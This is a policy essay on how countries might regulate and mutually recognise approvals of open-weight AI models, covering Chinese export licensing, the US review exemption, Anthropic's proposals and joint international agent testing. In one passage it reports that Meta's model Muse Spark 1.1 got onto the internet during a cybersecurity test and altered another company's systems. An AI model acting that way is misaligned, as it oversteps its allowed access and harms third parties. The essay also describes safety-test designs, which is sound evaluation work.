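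The exclusion for public technology is sensible because nobody could enforce a licence for files that anyone can already download. But the rules for new releases are oddly stricter about private transfers than about publication. Suppose a bank in Nairobi wants a private copy of a restricted Chinese model on its own servers. The developer would need a licence, and an official could ask who the bank was and what it wanted the model for. If the developer published the weights instead, it would get a licence automatically, and anyone could download them, including the bank and criminals.

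This makes sense if China wants its models to be popular, though it would be a strange way to prevent misuse. The spokesperson said the government wanted to support an open-source AI ecosystem. Registration already gives the ministry advance notice of what developers plan to publish, and the ministry could make the licence less automatic later. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke concluded in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply of open models, but was not doing so.

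### What does a Chinese export permit test for?

An export permit mainly means that the exporting country does not mind losing control of the technology. A model's size, training computation and rank indicate how advanced it is, but not whether it can help someone make a pathogen or break into a hospital's network. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese analysts said such updates to export controls are meant to protect national security and keep core technologies from leaving the country.

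The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. Publishing an outdated model may add little risk if attackers can already download equally capable ones. But if a model fell out of the top ten because closed models overtook it, publishing it could still give attackers something new, since they can't download the closed models.

The regime partly serves interests beyond China's own. The spokesperson warned that technology for generating malicious code could endanger humanity's common security if terrorists or criminals obtained it. The rules behind the existing list, MOFCOM's *中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录* (2023), also allow a ban to protect human health or safety. The English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives similar grounds for requiring a licence. If China refused to let a model out, other governments would have reason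 to ask whether the model was dangerous or had only been trained on data that included Chinese state secrets.

A permit would be less informative than a refusal. The announcement mentions no test of what a model could do to people abroad, and test results are not among the main items on the registration form. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out while registration was in force, although Moonshot's own tests had shown it was far better at hacking than K3. Officials may have decided it added little to what a rival open model already offered, but they have published no such assessment.

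A Gambian official would have been badly wrong to treat India's licence for Maiden's syrups as proof of safety. The US made the opposite mistake to India's when it restricted exports of strong encryption that would have made foreigners safer. Neither government was assessing how its exports would affect the safety of people abroad.

### The American review and its exemption

The American review has a more relevant aim, the safety of new frontier models. But *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that the Trump administration's guidelines exempted open-weight models made by American companies. The White House had no plans to publish the framework. In June the government had shown that it could get Anthropic to switch off two hosted models within hours. Its review therefore covered models it could still withdraw after release, but not American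 open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks the exemption covers Chinese open models too. He attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. Their campaign mainly opposed proposals to restrict Chinese models. He agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but he sees no reason to excuse their developers from the safety work expected of other developers.

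MacCarthy's best example is Meta. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because the company running the test made a mistake. The model then altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it would be absurd for the newer model to need less testing because Meta intended to publish its weights.

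MacCarthy considers two common objections:

**Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so testing them is pointless.** He replies that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning the model or distilling it into another. This reply is not very strong, because a closed model's provider can watch for such attempts and suspend the people involved. A better answer is to test what an open model can do without its safeguards, since some users will have that version. If it still can't give much help with an attack, the missing safeguards matter less.

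**Banning a dangerous model that anyone can download would reduce ordinary use but wouldn't do much against determined attackers.** MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on large clouds, and that American law can reach both. He compares the objection that such a ban is impossible to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. His argument works much better for American developers, because the government could test Muse Spark 1.2 before Meta uploaded it. An American review of a Chinese model that was already public would be only another import gate.

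MacCarthy accepts that the remaining problem lies outside American jurisdiction, and he wants the US to work with China on it. He would make access to the American market conditional on safety reviews for all models, open or closed, which would give the US something to bargain with. This could influence a Chinese company that sells services to Americans, but it would put less pressure on one that publishes its weights for free and makes its money in China.

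AI companies signed more voluntary commitments at the White House in September 2026. Such commitments can get a developer to test its models, but they don't by themselves give officials the legal power to stop it from publishing the weights if the tests go badly. MacCarthy considers the August framework voluntary in name only, because the government could threaten an uncooperative company with export controls.

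### The export rule that left published weights alone

The US came close to controlling the export of weights in January 2025, when the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule mainly concerned chips, but it also required licences to send the weights of certain advanced closed models abroad. CCID's *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a Chinese research institute's translation of the rule, describes these as models with both civilian and military uses. The threshold was 10^26 calculations in training, the same number China later proposed.

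The rule did not apply to published weights. American export regulations generally exclude information that anyone can obtain, much as the encryption rules once exempted printed books. A developer that needed a licence to send its model to a partner in India could therefore have avoided it by publishing the weights. The department also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open model, because foreigners could already get something better for free. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

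The Yuyuan Tantian post contrasted China's openness with this rule and said China "did not take this path". But China's draft, as written, is stricter about published weights. A Chinese developer would need at least an automatic licence for a new open release above the thresholds, while an American developer would have needed none.

### What Anthropic wants

In July 2026, as American officials discussed restrictions on Chinese models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build AI more powerful than America's and use it for war or repression. He thinks it doesn't matter whether such a model has open weights, since the most dangerous one might go secretly to the Chinese army. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will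 behave dangerously, and he thinks open weights may increase these risks.

Amodei opposes stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models. Legitimate companies are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks, so a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without making anyone much safer. Instead, Anthropic wants the US to do three things:

1. Keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and stop smuggling.
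2. Crack down on large-scale distillation of American models.
3. Require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and whether the model follows its developer's intentions.

Only the third is source control in the ordinary sense. The first is one country's attempt to limit what developers in another can build, and it mostly serves Amodei's aim of keeping the US ahead. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes a similar point. Anthropic sells its models to the US government, so its objection is to the wrong state having powerful AI. That may be good American policy, but the firm says it is not a safety argument. A Kenyan official could make much the same criticism of China's export list.

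The testing proposal could help other countries more, because an attack using an open model can hurt people anywhere. Amodei disputes the technology industry's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks biology may especially favour attackers, since a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years to deploy. He would rather settle such questions by testing than assume the answer.

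Amodei adds that testing "would need to be global", with the Chinese Communist Party's agreement. This is the hardest part of the plan, but without it a Chinese developer might soon publish the equivalent of any model that the US had stopped. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would also suffer from them.

### Do these rules favour closed developers?

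Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain if governments made open ones harder to release. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accuses it of regulatory capture, which here means persuading the government to write rules that rivals can't easily meet. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also been warning policymakers about powerful open models. But OpenAI then signed the industry letter defending open weights, which left Anthropic as the most prominent company that hadn't, as Axios reported five days later. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks was still accusing Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, of using fear of AI to get rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

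Mishcon de Reya agrees that a rich company can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small open-source team. Anthropic would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya considers this the right approach, as long as AI companies don't set the threshold alone. Testing costs also seem unlikely to stop the developers of the largest open models. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October 2026, and Meta is far richer.

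A stronger form of the objection is that the tests could keep open models off the market even if the same rule applied to hosted models. Suppose two developers have equally capable models that could help with a cyberattack. The first might pass because it hosts its model, monitors users and blocks suspicious requests. The second might fail because it wants to publish its weights and can't offer any of those protections.

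The different result would be fair if the risks really differed, and there is good evidence that they do for hacking. But governments would have to decide how much extra risk to accept in return for cheaper models and more independence from American providers. China's commerce ministry has little reason to count the harm to a Kenyan bank, and an American regulator would have little reason to count the benefits to a Kenyan hospital that can't afford a closed model.

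## What could countries still recognise in each other's approvals?

Countries can still accept each other's evidence about a model, such as test results and incident reports. They can also accept approvals of hosted models, because the provider can switch those models off if the approval was a mistake. Accepting another country's permission to publish weights achieves much less, because the model will be available everywhere either way. Governments have published three joint tests of AI models through their main network, but no government appears to have accepted another's result in place of its own.

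### What would a country be promising?

Suppose a developer in country A wants to publish a model that is very good at finding software flaws. A's regulator tests it and permits publication. Country B's regulator reads the same test results and objects, because many of B's hospitals run old, badly protected software. The two countries have agreed to accept each other's approvals, but that agreement could mean several things.

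B may have promised only that it won't block the model's entry. For a medicine this would be a large concession, because B would give up its right to stop shipments at the port. But B never had a practical way to keep published weights out, so the promise changes little for them. B gives up only the right to order local websites to delete their copies, which would have made the model harder to find.

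B may instead have promised to let its businesses and public agencies use the model lawfully without a second review. This promise still has a practical effect, because without it B could make hospitals wait until its own regulator had checked the model, and most hospitals would obey.

Whether B should promise this depends on why it objects. If B fears that the model gives bad medical advice, a second review would protect its patients, and B should be reluctant to give it up. But if B fears hackers abroad, reviewing what its hospitals use won't stop them, and B may as well let the hospitals' security staff use the model too. B could also keep its ordinary negligence laws, so a hospital would still be responsible for the treatment it gives, whichever model it uses.

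Under the most far-reaching promise, B would agree in advance that A's permission to publish a model counts as B's consent, and A would do the same for B. It isn't obvious what A gains, since it can already permit publication without asking B. But B would lose much of its standing to complain if someone later used the model to shut down its hospitals, because A could reply that B had agreed to such releases. B would have delegated a worldwide decision to a regulator with no more reason to count B's losses than the home government had in the ten-country example.

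| What B promises | What B gives up | What changes for attackers abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Not to block the files | Orders to local websites to delete copies | Nothing |
| To allow lawful use without a second review | The power to make businesses and agencies wait | Nothing |
| To let A publish on B's behalf | Its standing to object | They get the model with B's consent |

No international agreement bars anyone from publishing an advanced model without other countries' consent. If such an agreement existed, delegating approval to one country would matter more, because that country's approval would remove a real restriction.

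### What can B do after publication?

Country B can still control which AI models its banks and hospitals use, unless it has promised not to, but it can do little about private users until one of them commits a crime.

B has the least power over attackers abroad, though it can ask the countries where they live for help. About 80 countries have joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty that requires them to make hacking a crime and to assist each other's investigations, but Russia and China have not. B can also fix its hospitals' software before anyone attacks it. This works against attackers anywhere, but B needs to know what the model can do, preferably before its release.

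### Sharing test results without sharing decisions

Country B can accept country A's measurements of a model and still reject A's decision to approve it. Suppose A finds that the model completes a simulated attack on a small company in one of ten attempts. B can use this result without repeating the test. But whether the risk is acceptable to B depends on how well its hospitals can defend themselves and how much it expects to gain from the model, so the two governments can reasonably disagree. OECD countries already accept each other's safety data on chemicals while making their own decisions about them.

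Most countries would benefit from sharing test results because testing takes specialists and money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Governments increasingly run their own evaluations and often specialise in the risks that matter most to them. A small country could rely on Britain for hacking tests and spend its own money on testing models in local languages.

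Published weights make some of this easier. B can compare checksums to confirm that the developer published the same file that A tested, and it can repeat any test without the developer's permission. But because users can alter the model, A should also test it without its safeguards, and B should treat the result as the least that a determined attacker could achieve.

Two institutes can also get different results from the same model because they test it differently. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, an institute that allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while one that allows ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). Neither has made an error, but a minister who compared their headline results could draw the wrong conclusion.

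The institutes are trying to reduce such differences. In July 2026 their network completed its first guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers how to choose tests, set up the model, score its answers and draw out its full abilities. France's institute recommends that evaluators decide before testing which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. A and B could use this advice to agree which test results would worry them both before they know which developer's model is involved.

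Some results will remain hard to share. Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency but would withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about biological weapons, because they could help attackers or leak into training data. One country might therefore have to trust another's score without seeing the test.

National laws also cover different models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that 17 jurisdictions define general-purpose AI, and 15 of them define it by a written description or by the kind of content a model produces. The other two, the EU and South Korea, define it by a property of the model and add a numerical threshold. One country's law may therefore require a test for a model that another country's law doesn't cover. This makes it harder for the second country to recognise the whole approval, but it can still read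 the test result.

### What the joint tests have actually done

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described the change as part of a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

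Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined every joint testing exercise the network had published and found three: a pilot in November 2024, a second in February 2025 and a third in July 2025. The second covered cybersecurity and how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) says the exercise was meant to build a better shared way of testing across languages.

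The third exercise tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the other on cybersecurity. Singapore's part used 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. In some, the user openly asked the agent to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others, the request was innocent but contained a trap, such as a password in one of the tweets the agent had to post from a file.

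The institutes translated the tasks from English into eight other languages. Singapore ran them on a closed-weight model and a smaller open-weight one. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and people checked the judgments. Seah and colleagues don't name any of the models and write that test results were "not the primary focus". The institutes wanted to find out how to test agents, so B could learn a lot from the report about designing a test but couldn't use it to decide whether to trust a particular product.

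Adan and colleagues report that the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If a government in East Africa accepted a passing result from Britain or Singapore without having people check the Kiswahili answers, the result for Kiswahili could be much less reliable than the one for English.

The work was also unevenly divided. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, translated and annotated the Kiswahili material and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model in any exercise. They found none for Canada either, so national wealth doesn't fully explain the difference. They couldn't tell whether either country had chosen its role. A country in this position can contribute useful knowledge but may not be able to check a result it doubts.

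The US took no part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the network. But the US hasn't left the network. Its standards institute, NIST, hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025 and said it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions (NIST, 2026). Smaller groups have also continued testing. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) jointly studied how agents leak data during ordinary use, following up on a problem from the third exercise.

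The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 was closer to what a regulator needs, because it named the model and appeared before the weights were public. But neither government could stop Moonshot from publishing them, and no other country had to act on the assessment.

Formal recognition remains a proposal. Meltzer (2023) proposed in *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models* that trade agreements include commitments to recognise AI audits. More recently, Costa Rica called for "pathways towards mutual recognition of testing, auditing, and certification", according to a United Nations transcript. It wanted countries to start with shared terms, comparable risk categories and consistent documents, which suggests they are still far from accepting each other's results.

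### Incident reports

Countries can also tell each other when a model has caused harm. If the model is hosted, the provider can then block the misuse. If its weights are public, a report can still help B find a weakness in its own systems and help A judge the next release.

Reports are most useful when governments share their concerns as well as accidents. FAA analysts estimated how many more Boeing 737 MAX crashes to expect, but the estimate became public only a year later, long after the second crash. Foreign regulators, who had the power to ground the plane, could have used it.

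In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), signed on 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. They also recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and about AI systems escaping human control, but they agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for sharing it would help.

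The declaration is even weaker on open weights. Developers promised to be able to shut down model operations "within their control", which leaves out copies on other people's computers. They acknowledged the risk that users will remove safeguards, but nobody promised to warn other governments before publishing weights. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak.

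Many governments aren't ready to exchange such reports. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The victim of an attack that used an open-weight model may also not know which model to report.

### Approvals limited to hosted access

Ordinary recognition works much better if A approves the model only for hosted use. B can rely on A's review to let its hospitals use the model, and withdraw permission if the model performs badly. The provider can then block users in B. Countries accept foreign medicines in a similar way, keeping the power to suspend them.

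B would need the provider to answer its reports of misuse quickly, including reports about customers in other countries, because blocking users in B does not stop an attacker elsewhere. A's approval should also state that it covers only hosting. To publish the weights later, the developer would need a new decision, based on tests without the safeguards and monitoring that had made the hosted version acceptable.

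B would still depend on A and the provider, as foreign users of Anthropic's models found in June 2026. A could agree to warn B before ending its access, but would probably insist on an exception for emergencies. The provider also has to protect the weights from theft, since a thief could publish them and make a model approved only for limited release available worldwide.

### Could countries certify each other's regulators?

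Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed certifying countries instead of individual models. A new International AI Organization would run the system:

1. It would set minimum standards for the most advanced AI.
2. It would check whether each country had put the standards into law and could enforce them.
3. Member countries would ban imports of goods if an uncertified country had supplied any of the AI involved in making them.
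4. Members could also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.

Each government would still supervise its own companies. This is meant to protect trade secrets, since foreign inspectors wouldn't need to see how an American or Chinese developer trained its model. A small country could ask the organisation to inspect its companies on its behalf. The standards might require licences for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips and for any model trained with more than 10^24 calculations, a hundredth of the threshold in China's draft export rules.

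Trager and colleagues also suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Countries often fail to punish a partner that breaks an agreement because each would prefer the others to bear the burden. Under this rule, a member that kept buying from an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, so members would enforce the restrictions by default.

Trager and colleagues took the idea from aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The share of countries complying with the task force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This shows outside assessment can change national rules, though they concede the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

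A certificate would show B that A had a competent regulator, which is what the FDA checked for in each European medicines agency before relying on its inspections. It wouldn't show that A had made the right decision about a particular model. The FAA would surely have earned a certificate in 2017, but that year it approved the 737 MAX, which was grounded in 2019 after two fatal crashes.

#### Would the trade restrictions hold for published weights?

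If A lost its certificate, B could use the import ban to refuse cars that ran on A's models and to stop companies from selling software built with them, but it couldn't stop someone from downloading the weights. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls would have to evolve.

The ban would also be hard to apply to ordinary goods. A furniture maker might have used an uncertified model to design a chair, and B could not tell this from the chair or its invoice. B could ask importers to declare which models they had used, but it would often be unable to check their answers.

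The ban could still be useful as a threat. A may care more about selling cars to B than about letting one developer publish its weights for free, so it might regulate the developer before publication. B would then have some influence over the release itself, which it can't get from checks at its own border. But the threat has to be believable, and a ban on everything made with Chinese or American AI would cover so much trade that most governments would hesitate to impose it. Trager and colleagues also warn that the departure of a few large markets could unravel the system.

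Chip controls like America's existing ones could delay an uncertified country's next model but wouldn't affect weights that people already had. Trager and colleagues recognise that containing a trained model is harder than regulating its development, so they want the rules to apply before and during training.

### Notice before publication

A could also agree to give other governments notice, say 30 days, before it lets a developer publish. A would send B the test results and ask the developer to let B's institute test the model on the developer's servers. B could comment, and A would have to reply before making the final decision.

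Countries already accept a similar duty for some projects near their borders. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a government planning a project such as a nuclear plant must notify countries that the project might seriously harm, share its environmental assessment and take account of their comments. The government can still go ahead with the project. The duty is easy to neglect. In 2016 the treaty's compliance committee found that Britain had broken the convention by not notifying other countries about its planned nuclear plant at Hinkley Point. Britain later contacted them, and construction continued.

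Notice is more valuable for AI models than this record suggests, because B can use the time even if A ignores its comments. B's institute could discover that the model easily breaks into a common hospital system, and the system's manufacturer could send out a fix before the weights were published. Moonshot gave something like informal notice when it announced Kimi K3 before publishing the weights, which left time for the British and American assessment.

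A formal rule would give B more than the consent rules for modified organisms do in one respect. Those rules apply to shipments, so they would not cover published weights, which have no destination. But B would have no right to refuse. China's registration rule could supply some of the advance information, although at present only the Chinese government receives it.

Delay is the most obvious drawback. In Raschka's comparison, the best Chinese open model led the best American one by three months, and a thirty-day wait would take up about a third of that lead. A developer that had to wait could lose much of its advantage to a rival that didn't, and hospitals and researchers would get useful models later. The agreement could limit this by requiring notice only for models that exceed the best public ones on tests of dangerous abilities.

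Secrecy is harder to manage. A notice that a model can break into a particular system helps defenders, but also any government that wants to break in first. The more countries A warns, the more likely someone is to leak the details. According to Trager and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency restricts intelligence from its members to a few staff, makes them sign confidentiality agreements and can receive the intelligence in private briefings. A could similarly send most governments a general warning and give the technical details only to the companies that need to fix their software. B would then have to comment without seeing all the evidence.

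B might also object for reasons unrelated to safety, such as protecting its own AI company or disliking the model's answers about its president. As in the Gulfstream dispute, A might suspect protectionism even when B's concern was real. The agreement could require B to give evidence of a specific harm that would cross its border, as an EU country must explain why a medicine poses a serious risk. This would make weak objections easier to dismiss, though A would still be the one judging them.

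If B wants more than a chance to comment, the remaining option is a binding joint decision before publication. A would have to keep the weights private until the group agreed to release them, which would give B a say over the copies that attackers abroad could later use. This would go well beyond mutual recognition, because A would give up its power to approve the release alone. Other governments could then deprive A's people of a model that A considered safe. The US and China have shown little sign of accepting this. Any such agreement would have to cover mistaken refusals as well as mistaken approvals.

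### Developers outside the agreement

If A and B agree on a notice period but country C doesn't join, a developer in C can publish a similar model while A's developer is still waiting. A's developer might even move to C. A and B would then accept the delay but get only part of its benefit.

How much this matters depends on which country C is, since nearly all leading models come from the US and China. Neither government signed the Paris Declaration. Some American companies did, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. But Meta and the Chinese developers didn't sign, so many of the companies that publish the most capable open weights made no promise.

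China isn't in the testing network either. It has supported a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. The World Internet Conference says the organisation's purposes include safe and fair AI development. China and the US wouldn't need to join the same organisation to exchange warnings about dangerous models. A narrow arrangement about hacking or biological weapons might be easier to negotiate than shared standards for all advanced AI.

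Members could offer C reasons to join, such as help with testing or access to chips, and threaten trade restrictions if it refused. They could also make their notice rule less burdensome by letting a developer publish early if someone outside the agreement had already released an equally dangerous model. This exception would be sensible for a single release, but over many releases it could let developers in C determine how early everyone else publishes.

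B can still test C's models without an agreement, because it can download the weights like anyone else. But it would start testing on the same day that attackers could start using the model.
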